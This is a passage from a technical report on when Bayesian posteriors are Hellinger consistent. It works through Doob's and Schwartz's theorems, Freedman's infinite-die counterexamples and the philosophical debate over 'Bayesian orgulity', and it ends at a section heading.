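# Hellinger consistency of Bayesian posteriors: when a learner converges on the true distribution, and when it does not

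## What it means for a Bayesian learner to find the true distribution

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as it observes data. Here, each hypothesis is itself a probability distribution over the possible observations. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to these candidate distributions before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the learner's updated probabilities for the candidates. The posterior is consistent if, as data accumulate, it concentrates around the distribution that generates them. In Hellinger consistency, closeness to that distribution is measured by the Hellinger distance, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are.

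Statisticians have long known that the posterior converges on the true distribution when an observation can take only finitely many values, as with a coin or a die, provided the prior does not exclude the truth. Convergence is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many possible values. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, warned that some Bayesians in this case "will become more and more convinced of the wrong answer" as data come in. The infinite case matters because much of modern Bayesian statistics uses priors over very large families of distributions. Hjort (2026), in *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics*, explains that a model with a fixed, finite set of parameters can never be fully correct, whereas a prior over a large enough family may cover most of the mechanisms that could plausibly have produced the data.

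### A learner with two coins

Suppose a learner knows that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6. The learner has no reason to prefer either possibility, so each gets a prior probability of one half. The coin is in fact fair, so the true distribution, f0, gives heads probability 0.5, and the false candidate, f, gives it probability 0.6.

The likelihood of a candidate is the probability of the observed data if that candidate were true. A head is 1.2 times as probable under the 0.6 coin as under the fair one, and a tail is 0.8 times as probable. Multiplying these factors over all n tosses gives the likelihood ratio,

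R_n(f) = [f(X₁)/f0(X₁)] × … × [f(X_n)/f0(X_n)],

and Bayes' theorem says that the odds on f against f0 after the data are the prior odds times R_n(f). Say the first ten tosses include six heads. Then R_n is 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, about 1.22, and the posterior probability of the wrong coin rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The learner's predictive distribution, meaning the distribution for the next observation, is the average of the candidates weighted by the posterior. Here it puts the probability of heads at 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.555, which neither candidate agrees with.

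Logarithms make the long run easier to see, since they turn the product into a sum. Each head moves the log odds 0.182 towards the wrong coin and each tail moves them 0.223 towards the right one. Heads and tails are equally common, so the average movement is about 0.0204 per toss towards the truth. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of f from f0,

KL(f0, f) = ∫ f0 ln(f0/f),

with a sum in place of the integral for a coin. Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, note that the statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of such an evidence ratio the weight of evidence, and KL(f0, f) is the weight of evidence against f that one observation supplies on average. After 1,000 tosses the log odds have moved by about 20, which takes a learner who began undecided to odds of roughly 700 million to one on the fair coin. A learner who began at 99 to 1 on the wrong coin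 needs about 225 tosses, on average, to get back to even odds.

These are averages, and chance matters a good deal early on. The standard deviation of the log odds after n tosses is about 0.2√n. At 100 tosses, the expected movement and the standard deviation are both about 2.0. The wrong coin is still ahead if 56 or more tosses are heads, which happens about 14 percent of the time. At 1,000 tosses, the expected movement is 20.4 and the standard deviation is 6.4, so the wrong coin leads less than once in a thousand trials. The expected movement grows like n and the standard deviation like √n, so the expected movement eventually becomes much larger. By the law of large numbers, (1/n) ln R_n(f) converges to −KL(f0, f) with probability 1.

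### Distances between distributions

With two candidates, the posterior either settles on the fair coin or does not, so "close to the truth" needs no definition. A learner who thinks the probability of heads could be any number between 0 and 1 typically gives zero prior probability to any exact value, including 0.5. The posterior can then at most gather near the truth, and whether it does may depend on how we measure distance.

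Total variation distance is the most direct measure. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and for densities f and g it equals half of ∫|f − g|. It runs from 0 to 1. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense: KL(f, g) and KL(g, f) generally differ, and it is infinite if f0 gives positive probability to a region where f is zero. The Hellinger distance H compares the square roots of the densities,

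H²(f, g) = ∫ (√f − √g)² = 2 − 2∫√(fg).

The second form comes from expanding the square and noting that each density integrates to 1. The integral ∫√(fg), called the affinity, is 1 for identical densities and 0 for densities that never overlap, so H² runs from 0 to 2. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, trace a similar quantity to Ernst Hellinger's 1907 work and credit Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 study of infinite products of measures with popularizing it.

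Conventions for the Hellinger distance vary, which matters when comparing theorems. Some papers, including *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025), put a factor of one half in front of the integral so that the squared distance runs from 0 to 1. *New approaches to Bayesian consistency* (Walker, 2004) defines H without the factor but uses h = H²/2 in much of its analysis. A few older texts call the square the Hellinger distance. This report defines H² without the factor of one half.

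Several inequalities tie the measures together, and Gibbs and Su collect them:

H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H,  H² ≤ KL,  2TV² ≤ KL.

The inequality H² ≤ KL(f0, f) follows from the fact that ln t is never more than t − 1. This implies that the average of ln √(f/f0) under f0 is at most ∫√(f f0) − 1, and multiplying both sides by −2 reverses the inequality and gives KL(f0, f) ≥ H². So a small KL divergence forces a small Hellinger distance, but a small Hellinger distance does not force a small KL divergence. For example, if f0 is uniform on the unit interval and f is uniform on its first 99.9 percent, H² is about 0.001, yet KL(f0, f) is infinite because one observation in the last 0.1 percent of the interval would rule out f. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows a partial converse: if the ratio f0/f never exceeds some number e^b, KL is at most a constant times (1 + b)H².

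Hellinger distance and total variation, by contrast, bound each other without any such condition, so a sequence of densities that converges to f0 in one also converges in the other. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) therefore treats consistency in the two senses as the same thing. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a slightly sharper upper bound, TV ≤ H√(1 − H²/4). For the two coins, TV is 0.1 and this bound gives 0.1005.

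Weak convergence is a weaker condition than any of these. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to f0 if the average of every bounded continuous function under the sequence tends to its average under f0. On the real line, when f0 has a density, this is equivalent to convergence of the cumulative distribution functions. The Prokhorov metric is one way to measure weak closeness, and Gibbs and Su show that it never exceeds total variation. There is no general upper bound on total variation in terms of the Prokhorov metric.

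### Why weak closeness is not enough

Let f0 be the uniform density on the unit interval, and let f be the density that alternates between 2 and 0 on 200 consecutive pieces of length 0.005, starting with 2. The cumulative distribution of f rises twice as fast as that of f0 on one piece and is flat on the next, so the two never differ by more than 0.005. The mean of f is 0.4975 instead of 0.5. As the pieces get shorter, these differences shrink to zero and f converges weakly to f0.

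The Hellinger distance does not shrink at all. On half of the interval √f is √2 and on the other half it is 0, so ∫√f is √2/2 and

H²(f0, f) = 2 − 2 × (√2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586,

however short the pieces are. Total variation is stuck at 0.5 for the same reason. The event that an observation lands on one of the pieces with height 2 has probability 1 under f and one half under the uniform.

| False candidate and truth | Largest gap in cumulative probability | Total variation | H² | KL(f0, f) |
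|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 coin, fair coin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0204 |
| Alternating density with 200 pieces, uniform | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.586 | infinite |

The alternating density looks twenty times closer to its true distribution by the first column than the 0.6 coin does to the fair coin, but it is much farther away by every other column.

How much this matters depends on what the learner wants. Someone estimating a mean, or the probability of falling below some threshold, loses nothing from a posterior full of alternating densities, and few people need the probability of an event made of a hundred tiny intervals. But weak closeness is nearly useless for estimating the density itself. Barron and colleagues object that weak neighbourhoods contain many distributions that do not resemble f0 in any practical sense. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*,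 make the same point about densities that oscillate faster and faster while still converging weakly. Andrew Barron's 1988 counterexample to Hellinger consistency is also built from alternating densities.

A coin toss has only two outcomes, so distributions on it that are close in the weak topology are also close in total variation and Hellinger distance. Weak and Hellinger consistency are therefore equivalent in this case.

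### The posterior as a ratio

To study where the posterior goes, take A to be the set of densities the learner ought to abandon, for example all f with H(f, f0) greater than some ε. Its posterior probability after n observations is

Π(A | X₁, …, X_n) = ∫_A R_n(f) Π(df) / ∫ R_n(f) Π(df).

Both integrals average the likelihood ratio over the prior Π, the numerator over only the bad densities and the denominator over all densities. For the two coins, the numerator is R_n/2 and the denominator is R_n/2 + 1/2. The learner does not know f0 and so cannot compute R_n, but can still compute the posterior because f0 cancels. Including f0 lets an analyst who knows it see what makes the ratio large or small. The posterior probability of A goes to zero if the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator.

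Averaging the numerator under f0 cannot show that it shrinks. For the coins, the average of R_n(f) is exactly 1 for every n, because each toss contributes a factor of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. After many tosses R_n is nearly always tiny, but in rare cases it is large enough to keep the average at 1. The alternating density is an extreme case. With data from the uniform, each observation has an even chance of landing where f is zero, so R_n equals 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ and is otherwise 0.

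Taking the square root first tames the rare large values. The observations are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages, and with E₀ for the average under f0,

E₀√R_n(f) = (E₀√(f(X)/f0(X)))ⁿ = (∫ f0 √(f/f0))ⁿ = (∫√(f f0))ⁿ.

The last integral is the affinity, which is 1 − H²/2. Hence

E₀√R_n(f) = (1 − H²(f, f0)/2)ⁿ.

This formula is exact for every n and depends on f only through its Hellinger distance from f0. It holds even for the alternating density, where KL is infinite. In that case 1 − H²/2 is √2/2, so the formula gives 2^(−n/2), which agrees with the direct calculation 2⁻ⁿ × √(2ⁿ). For any f at positive Hellinger distance from the truth, the expected √R_n falls exponentially at a rate determined by that distance. This is the main reason proofs about Bayesian posteriors so often use Hellinger distance, even when the goal is a result about total variation.

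For the two coins, 1 − H²/2 is about 0.99494, and its thousandth power is 0.0062. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average 0.0062 reaches 1 at most 0.62 percent of the time, so the wrong coin leads after 1,000 tosses with probability at most 0.0062. The actual probability is about 0.0007, but the bound requires only H and the number of tosses. The same power gives the distance between the distributions of the two coins' 1,000-toss records. By the product rule in *Distribution free M-estimation*, the squared Hellinger distance in the halved convention is 1 − 0.0062. Total variation is at least as large, so someone who saw only the record could tell the coins apart almost without error.

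If the prior covers finitely many densities and gives f0 positive probability π₀, the formula shows that the posterior converges to f0. Since R_n(f0) is always 1, the denominator is at least π₀. For each false candidate f, Markov's inequality applied to √R_n(f) shows that the probability of R_n(f) exceeding an exponentially small threshold is itself exponentially small. These probabilities have a finite sum over n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, R_n(f) exceeds the threshold only finitely often. The false candidates therefore contribute finitely many terms to the numerator, all eventually exponentially small, and their total posterior probability goes to 0.

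When the prior spreads over infinitely many densities, both halves of the argument can fail without further assumptions. If f0 has no prior probability of its own, the denominator may also shrink, and one has to show that it shrinks slowly. In the numerator, each bad density has only a tiny chance of fitting the data by accident, but there may be so many bad densities that some always do.

### Three statements about convergence

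The posterior is weakly consistent if, with probability 1, the posterior probability of every weak neighbourhood of f0 tends to 1. Such a neighbourhood consists of the distributions that give nearly the right average to each of a few chosen bounded continuous functions. The posterior is Hellinger consistent if, for every ε > 0,

Π({f : H(f, f0) > ε} | X₁, …, X_n) → 0 with probability 1.

"With probability 1" refers to infinite sequences of data drawn from f0. A fair coin could land heads forever, and the learner in the earlier example would then settle on the wrong coin, but such sequences have total probability 0. Hellinger closeness implies weak closeness, so Hellinger consistency implies weak consistency. The alternating densities show why the converse may not hold. Diaconis and Freedman, who worked with the weak notion, remarked that it makes consistency fairly easy to achieve, so a failure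 of weak consistency is serious.

The predictive distribution is Hellinger consistent if its Hellinger distance from f0 tends to 0 with probability 1. Barron and colleagues proved that Hellinger consistency of the posterior implies this, and *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) has parallel results for weak convergence and total variation. The converse is false, because a posterior could put half its probability on the alternating density f and half on its mirror image 2 − f, which is 0 wherever f is 2. Their average is 1 everywhere, as is f0, so the learner would predict the next observation as well as possible while giving no probability to densities near f0.

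Each of these is a statement about a pair, one prior and one true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman define consistency for such a pair, and call a prior consistent without qualification only if it is consistent at every possible truth. The learner who considers only two coins finds the truth if the real coin's heads probability is 0.5 or 0.6. If it is 0.7, the posterior converges on 0.6. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) describes consistency as a check on Bayesian updating by an imagined oracle, who knows the true value and asks whether the learner would find it. The learner has no access to the oracle and cannot tell whether its prior is consistent at the truth.

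For coin tosses, consistency is easy to check. Diaconis and Freedman state that the posterior is consistent at a given heads probability exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around it. A uniform prior between 0.6 and 1 therefore gives a posterior that is consistent at 0.8 but not at 0.5, while a uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives one that is consistent everywhere. When observations can take infinitely many values, positive prior probability in every weak neighbourhood of the truth no longer guarantees consistency.

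## 1949–1965: Doob's theorem and Freedman's counterexamples

The American probabilist Joseph Doob published the first general theorem on posterior consistency in 1949. It covers observations with infinitely many possible values. Doob treated the true distribution as a random draw from the learner's prior, rather than as fixed, and showed that the posterior then converges to it with probability 1.

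Doob only outlined the proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a complete one. The observations and the hypotheses must belong to complete separable metric spaces, or to well-behaved (Borel) subsets of them, and no two hypotheses may be the same distribution. The posterior is then consistent at every hypothesis in some set of prior probability 1. The theorem assumes nothing about the number of parameters or the smoothness of the densities. If the hypotheses are densities on the real line and we measure distance by H, the conclusion is Hellinger consistency.

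### The martingale argument

The posterior probability of any set B of densities can change with each observation, but the learner's expected change is always zero. With the two coins, six heads in ten tosses left the 0.6 coin with posterior probability 0.550. Another head would raise this to 0.595 and a tail would lower it to 0.495. The learner gives those outcomes probabilities 0.555 and 0.445, so the expected posterior probability after the next toss is again 0.550. Mathematicians call a random sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one.

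A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. To see why, the posterior probability of B can be treated as the price of a share. A trader who buys a share whenever the price falls below 0.3 and sells it whenever the price rises above 0.7 gains at least 0.4 on each completed round and can lose at most 0.3 on a share still unsold. Under the learner's probabilities, the expected profit is zero, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The price therefore has probability 0 of swinging across that range forever. The same holds for any other pair of prices, so the price converges.

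The limit is the probability of B given the entire infinite sequence of observations. That sequence determines the true distribution, because the relative frequency of any event converges to its probability and the probabilities of countably many events determine a distribution. The limit is therefore 1 if the truth lies in B and 0 if it does not. Miller points out that most of the work in the proof goes into showing that the map from data to truth is measurable, meaning regular enough for the probabilities to be well defined. Applying the argument to a countable collection of neighbourhoods then gives consistency.

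"Probability 1" here means probability 1 under the learner's joint distribution for the truth and the data. If the joint probability of failure is 0, then the probability of failure under each possible truth, averaged over the prior, is also 0. The probability of failure must therefore be 0 at every truth, except perhaps on a set with prior probability 0.

Choi and Ramamoorthi found that the analogous claim can fail for observations that are independent but have different distributions. For example, suppose observation i is normal with variance 1 and mean θ/2^i. The later observations contain almost no information about θ, so with a standard normal prior the posterior variance never falls below 0.75, however long the sequence.

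### Countable priors and one-point priors

Suppose the learner has a finite or countably infinite list of distinct densities, each with positive prior probability. Doob's theorem allows failure only on a set of prior probability 0, which cannot contain any density on the list. So if f0 is on the list, its posterior probability tends to 1. The earlier proof for finitely many candidates used a sum over the false ones, and that sum may be infinite here. Doob's argument doesn't need the sum, so it holds even if there are false candidates arbitrarily close to f0. It gives no speed of convergence, but later results bound the learner's total prediction error in terms of the prior probability of the truth.

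Suppose the prior puts all its mass on one density g. Doob's theorem still applies, and the learner finds the truth with prior probability 1, because the prior is certain that the truth is g. If the truth is anything else, the posterior stays on g however much data the learner sees. Barron and colleagues used this case to criticise the theorem.

Miller replies that the example only shows what a badly chosen prior does. In a model with finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the posterior can be inconsistent only on a set of parameters with zero volume (Lebesgue measure). The same holds for a countable union of such models, and Agostino Nobile used this in 1994 to prove consistency for mixtures with an unknown number of components. But Miller concedes that the theorem cannot show whether the posterior is consistent at any particular truth. Infinite-dimensional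 families also have no natural counterpart of volume, and a set that has probability 0 under one sensible prior may have probability 1 under another.

The importance of the exceptional set depends on where the prior comes from. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), called Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature selects the parameter by a random mechanism whose probabilities we know. If instead the truth is fixed and the statistician has chosen the prior for convenience, it is important to know where the method fails. Diaconis and Freedman later likewise thought that a statistician with a really sharp prior should use it and ignore the null set, but that few people have such a prior in a problem with very many parameters.

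### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two learners who watch the same data. Suppose Ada and Ben assign probabilities P and Q, respectively, to events in an infinite sequence of observations. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P), then the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining sequence tends to 0 with probability 1 under Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the distance tends to 0 with probability 1 under P too.

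Suppose Ben is sure that a coin is fair, while Ada gives probability one half to the fair coin and one half to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The distance between their forecasts equals Ada's posterior probability for the 0.6 coin, because the two coins produce different long-run frequencies and Ben rules out the second. This distance goes to 0 if the coin is fair. If heads has probability 0.6, Ada's posterior probability for that coin goes to 1, while Ben remains sure that the coin is fair. This does not violate the theorem, because Ben gave that case probability 0.

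Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the assumption as agreement about which events are possible. This is stronger than it sounds, because the events include facts about the infinite future. Suppose Ada instead has a uniform prior over the probability of heads. She and Ben both give positive probability to every finite string of tosses, but she gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, while Ben gives it probability 1. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they give the same probability to heads on the next toss. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 1, and it stays 1 however many more tosses they see.

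The assumption holds when the prior gives the true density f0 a positive probability π₀. Ada's probability for any event is then at least π₀ times its true probability, so if we take Q to be the true distribution, her forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth. When the prior gives f0 zero probability, the assumption usually fails. Diaconis and Freedman note that it fails for the Dirichlet priors common in nonparametric work, so they weaken the conclusion. Two learners' forecasts merge weakly if they become indistinguishable in the weak sense. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under some regularity conditions, a prior is consistent at every truth exactly when anyone with any other prior is certain that their own forecasts will merge weakly with forecasts from the first prior. This gives consistency a meaning for subjective Bayesians who do not believe in a true distribution.

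### Freedman's infinite die

A learner repeatedly rolls a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and wants to know the probability of each face. In the example that Diaconis and Freedman cite from Freedman's 1963 paper, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so face i has probability (1/4)(3/4)^(i−1) and the average roll is 4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of this distribution. With probability 1, the posterior nevertheless converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which the average roll is 4/3. Freedman's general theorem shows that such a prior can make the posterior converge to any wrong distribution, as long as the true one gives positive probability to infinitely many faces.

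*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* describes the construction, in which the prior has point masses on two sequences of distributions, one approaching the truth and the other approaching the wrong answer. The masses near the truth shrink very fast.

The prior puts probability one half on Q, the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. It spreads the other half over P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in proportion to e^(−2^m), where P_m is the true distribution cut off after face m and rescaled to sum to 1. The total variation distance between P_m and the truth is (3/4)^m, so every neighbourhood of the truth contains some of these distributions and has positive prior probability.

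A roll of i is 3^(i−2) times as probable under the truth as under Q. The log-likelihood ratio against Q grows by an average of ln 9, about 2.2, per roll. But any roll above m permanently rules out P_m. Only candidates cut off at or beyond the largest roll so far survive, and their combined prior probability falls rapidly as that maximum increases.

| Rolls | Median largest roll | Log evidence against Q | Log prior odds for Q over the best survivor |
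|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 44 | 4,100 |
| 200 | 20 | 440 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 28 | 4,400 | 270 million |

Multiplying the number of rolls by 4/3 typically raises the largest roll by one. The evidence against Q then grows by a third, while the prior penalty on the best rival not yet ruled out doubles. The penalty therefore outgrows the evidence, and the posterior probability of Q tends to 1.

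This prior gives positive probability to each distribution on a countable list, so the learner would converge on any of them that was true. If the truth were P₃₀, no roll would ever exceed 30, and the posterior would eventually settle on P₃₀. The true distribution is a limit of distributions on the list but is not on the list. Adding it with prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would fix the failure within about 105 rolls, on average. A learner who does not know the truth cannot make sure in advance that it is on the list, because there are uncountably many candidates and only countably many can have positive probability.

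The prior gives positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood of the truth as well as every weak one, because weak convergence and convergence in total variation are equivalent for distributions on the positive integers. But it gives no probability near the truth in KL divergence, because KL(f0, P_m) is infinite for every m. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem requires this prior probability, and Bariletto and Walker treat it as the minimal condition for a well-specified model.

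Freedman blamed the learner's prejudice about the tails. At any stage the data cover only finitely many faces, but the learner must draw conclusions about all of them. In the simplified prior, the only hypothesis that sets no largest face also makes face 1 three times as probable as it is. Each new highest roll therefore pushes the learner towards overestimating the probability of face 1, the most common roll.

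Freedman also found priors that avoid this, built by breaking a stick of length 1. A random fraction S₁ of the stick becomes the probability of face 1, a random fraction S₂ of what remains becomes the probability of face 2, and so on. S_i is then the chance that a roll equals i, given that it is at least i. If the fractions are independent, the learner can estimate each S_i separately, as the heads probability of a coin that is tossed whenever a roll is i or more. The posterior for S_i concentrates at the true value if its prior gives positive probability to every interval between 0 and 1. The fractions must also be large enough on average to use up the whole stick. Priors of this type are consistent at every distribution on the integers. Diaconis and Freedman explain that a learner can choose almost any joint prior for the first N faces and break the rest of the stick independently, and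 so approximate any prior by a consistent one.

### What "most pairs" means

Freedman's 1963 counterexamples are open to the objection that he needed to know the true distribution to design a prior that would miss it. Diaconis and Freedman describe these priors as "constructed with malice aforethought". In 1965 Freedman answered the objection with a theorem covering all priors and all true distributions on the infinite die. It shows that the set of pairs of true distribution and prior for which the posterior is consistent is of the first category. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, for typical pairs the expected posterior probability of every nonempty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often as data accumulate, so the posterior does not settle even on a wrong answer.

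"First category" is a topological notion of smallness. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that contains no points of the set. A set is of the first category, or meagre, if countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. A property is "typical" if it fails only on a meagre set.

A set can be topologically small and still have probability 1. In an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, the relative frequency of heads converges to one half with probability 1. But whatever the first thousand tosses are, enough heads in a row will push the frequency above 0.9, and enough tails afterwards will bring it below 0.1. The sequences whose frequency swings like this forever are typical in the topological sense, and the sequences that obey the law of large numbers form a meagre set. So Freedman's theorem does not make it probable that a statistician's prior will fail,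 and it does not contradict Doob's.

In the proof, the truth gives every face positive probability, and the prior covers finitely many distributions. One of these, Q, differs from the truth but also gives every face positive probability. Each of the others gives probability 0 to at least one face, though they may be extremely close to the truth and have nearly all the prior probability. Every face eventually turns up, so the data rule out all the others, and after finitely many rolls the posterior probability of Q is exactly 1. Priors of this kind approximate every prior in the weak sense, and Freedman extended the failure from them to typical priors.

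The result damaged the reputation of Bayesian methods for infinite-dimensional problems. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* argues that the only justified conclusion was that a condition on the prior was missing, which seems right. Stick-breaking priors also come arbitrarily close to every prior, and they are always consistent on the integers, so a learner can avoid inconsistency there by changing the prior slightly. Still, the theorem shows that consistency does not hold for nearly every prior.

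### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

Before the first roll, the learner with the simplified prior is certain that the posterior will converge to the truth. Doob's theorem guarantees this certainty, but it is misplaced if the die is geometric with parameter 1/4. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) used such cases to object to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. He argued that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they show that Bayesian learners must have a kind of arrogance.

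In Belot's example, a learner sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and has to judge whether it is the expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats. Suppose the learner gives probability one half to tosses of a fair coin, which produce an irrational number with probability 1, and spreads the other half over all the repeating sequences, including 0.01 on the sequence of zeros. An adversary can keep this learner from ever settling on an answer. The adversary starts with nine zeros, which have probability 1/512 under the coin and leave the learner at least 91 percent sure that the number is rational. The adversary then switches to irregular digits until this confidence falls below 10 percent. Some string of digits must do this, because the learner still thinks an irrational number possible and expects to recognise one eventually. The adversary then returns to zeros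 and repeats the cycle forever.

Belot shows that a rich family of such sequences exists for every Bayesian learner. For the learner in the example, these sequences are topologically typical because the adversary can begin after any finite string, yet the learner assigns them a total probability of 0.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the topological standard defeats itself because it requires extreme opinions. A learner who gave every meagre set probability 0 would have to be certain in advance that the relative frequency of ones never settles down. They propose judging modesty instead by whether people with rival opinions let new facts resolve their disputes. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply misreads Belot, who does not endorse such strong conditions. They compare Belot's objection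 to Bruno de Finetti's complaint about countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. The rule forbids anyone to regard all the tickets in a countably infinite lottery as equally likely, and de Finetti thought rationality should not forbid this. In the same way, someone might reasonably leave a 1 percent chance that their opinions will never converge. On this reading, topology only supplies vivid examples, and the reply by Cisewski and colleagues does not answer the main complaint.

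In his 2015 reply, Simon Huttegger looks at large but finite samples instead of the limit. A learner who considers the two coins equally likely expects a roughly 16 percent chance of favouring the wrong one after 100 tosses. That chance shrinks as the sample grows but stays above zero for any finite sample. The learner is still certain that convergence will happen eventually, but this certainty looks much less arrogant because it implies no confidence about any particular date.

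Adam Elga's reply, which Nielsen and Stewart extend, gives up countable additivity. The martingale convergence theorem depends on it, so without it a Bayesian may doubt convergence or even be sure of failure. For example, suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that a fair coin generates all of a number's binary digits and that it generates only the first N, with zeros afterwards. Suppose also that each particular value of N has probability 0, as in de Finetti's lottery. The number is almost certainly irrational in the first case and rational in the second, but every finite string of digits has the same probability in both. The learner therefore knows from the start that their confidence that the number is rational will stay at one half forever, even after a million zeros.

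This answers Belot, since it shows that the core of Bayesianism does not require the arrogance. The drawbacks are serious, because Doob's theorem and the merging theorem then no longer hold in general, and the learner in the example is humble only because it could not learn anything from the data.

Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the objection against Bayesians with precise probabilities but argues that it does not carry over neatly to those whose opinions are represented by a set of probability functions. Each function gives probability 1 to its own convergence but can give a lower probability to that of the others, so the set can express doubt. But if the set is large enough to contain every prior with a positive density for the coin's heads probability, then after any number of tosses some member still puts nearly all its probability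 close to 0.9, and the learner's opinion never narrows.

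## 1965–1986: Schwartz's theorem and the Diaconis–Freedman counterexample

Lorraine Schwartz published her theorem on posterior consistency in 1965, the same year as Freedman's result on typical pairs. Doob's theorem allows the posterior to fail on a set of prior probability 0, but it does not identify that set. Schwartz instead fixed the true density f0 and found conditions under which the posterior probability of a set A of wrong densities goes to 0.

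Her conditions involve statistical tests. A test φ_n is a rule that turns n observations into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means rejecting f0 and 0 means keeping it. It can reject f0 when f0 is true, which happens at the rate E₀φ_n, or keep f0 when some f in A is true, which happens at the rate E_f(1 − φ_n), with E_f for the average under f. The posterior probability of A tends to 0 with probability 1 if

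- f0 is in the KL support of the prior, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to the set of densities with KL(f0, f) < δ, for every δ > 0; and
- there are tests φ_n and a number b > 0 such that, for all large n, E₀φ_n ≤ e^(−bn) and E_f(1 − φ_n) ≤ e^(−bn) for every f in A.

The same test has to work against every density in A. The test is only a device in the proof, so the learner never runs it and its design can depend on f0.

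Schwartz required only that both error rates tend to 0, but this guarantees a test whose error rates are exponentially small. Suppose some test on k observations has both error rates below 1/4. We can split n observations into n/k batches, apply the test to each, and reject f0 if the average result exceeds one half. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded variables is far from its expected value, and here it implies that both error rates of the combined test are at most e^(−n/(8k)).

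### The proof

In the ratio that gives the posterior probability of A, KL support keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. Take any c > 0 and let K be the set of densities with KL(f0, f) < c/2, which has positive prior probability. For each f in K, the law of large numbers says that (1/n) ln R_n(f) converges to −KL(f0, f), which is above −c/2. So e^(cn)R_n(f) grows without limit. By Fatou's lemma, the average of this quantity over K, weighted by the prior, also grows without limit. With probability 1, therefore,

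∫ R_n(f) Π(df) ≥ e^(−cn) for all large n,

and this holds for every c > 0. Bariletto and Walker use the same bound in their recent work on inconsistency.

For a learner with a uniform prior on a coin's heads probability, the denominator is about 0.04 after 1,000 fair tosses with 500 heads. It falls roughly like 1/√n, which is slower than any exponential. In the simplified version of Freedman's infinite die, the denominator comes almost entirely from the wrong distribution Q and falls like 9^(−n), so the bound fails for every c below ln 9.

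The tests deal with the numerator. A good test rejects f0 on the rare data sets with enormous likelihood ratios, so we can treat them separately:

Π(A | X₁, …, X_n) ≤ φ_n + (1 − φ_n) ∫_A R_n(f) Π(df) / ∫ R_n(f) Π(df).

The first term has average at most e^(−bn) under f0. These averages have a finite sum over n, so φ_n tends to 0 with probability 1. For the second term, multiplying by R_n(f) turns an average under f0 into an average under f, which gives

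E₀[(1 − φ_n)R_n(f)] ≤ E_f(1 − φ_n) ≤ e^(−bn)

for every f in A. The integral over A obeys the same bound. By Markov's inequality, (1 − φ_n) times the numerator exceeds e^(−bn/2) with probability at most e^(−bn/2), and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma this happens only finitely often. Choosing c = b/4 in the bound on the denominator leaves a second term of at most e^(−bn/4). The denominator bound has to hold for every c because b may be tiny.

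### Weak neighbourhoods always have tests

Let g₁, …, g_k be the bounded continuous functions that define a weak neighbourhood of f0, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any density outside the neighbourhood, the mean of at least one g_j differs from its mean under f0 by ε or more.

The test rejects f0 if the sample average of any g_j is more than ε/2 from its average under f0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a false rejection is at most 2k e^(−nε²/2), and the chance of failing to reject f0 when the data come from a given f outside the neighbourhood is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). With one function and ε = 0.1, both bounds are about 0.013 after 1,000 observations and below 10⁻²⁰ after 10,000. Neither bound depends on f, so both hold however many densities lie outside the neighbourhood and however rough they are.

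By Schwartz's theorem, KL support alone therefore gives weak consistency, which is enough for a learner who wants to estimate a mean or a cumulative distribution function.

### Hellinger neighbourhoods may not

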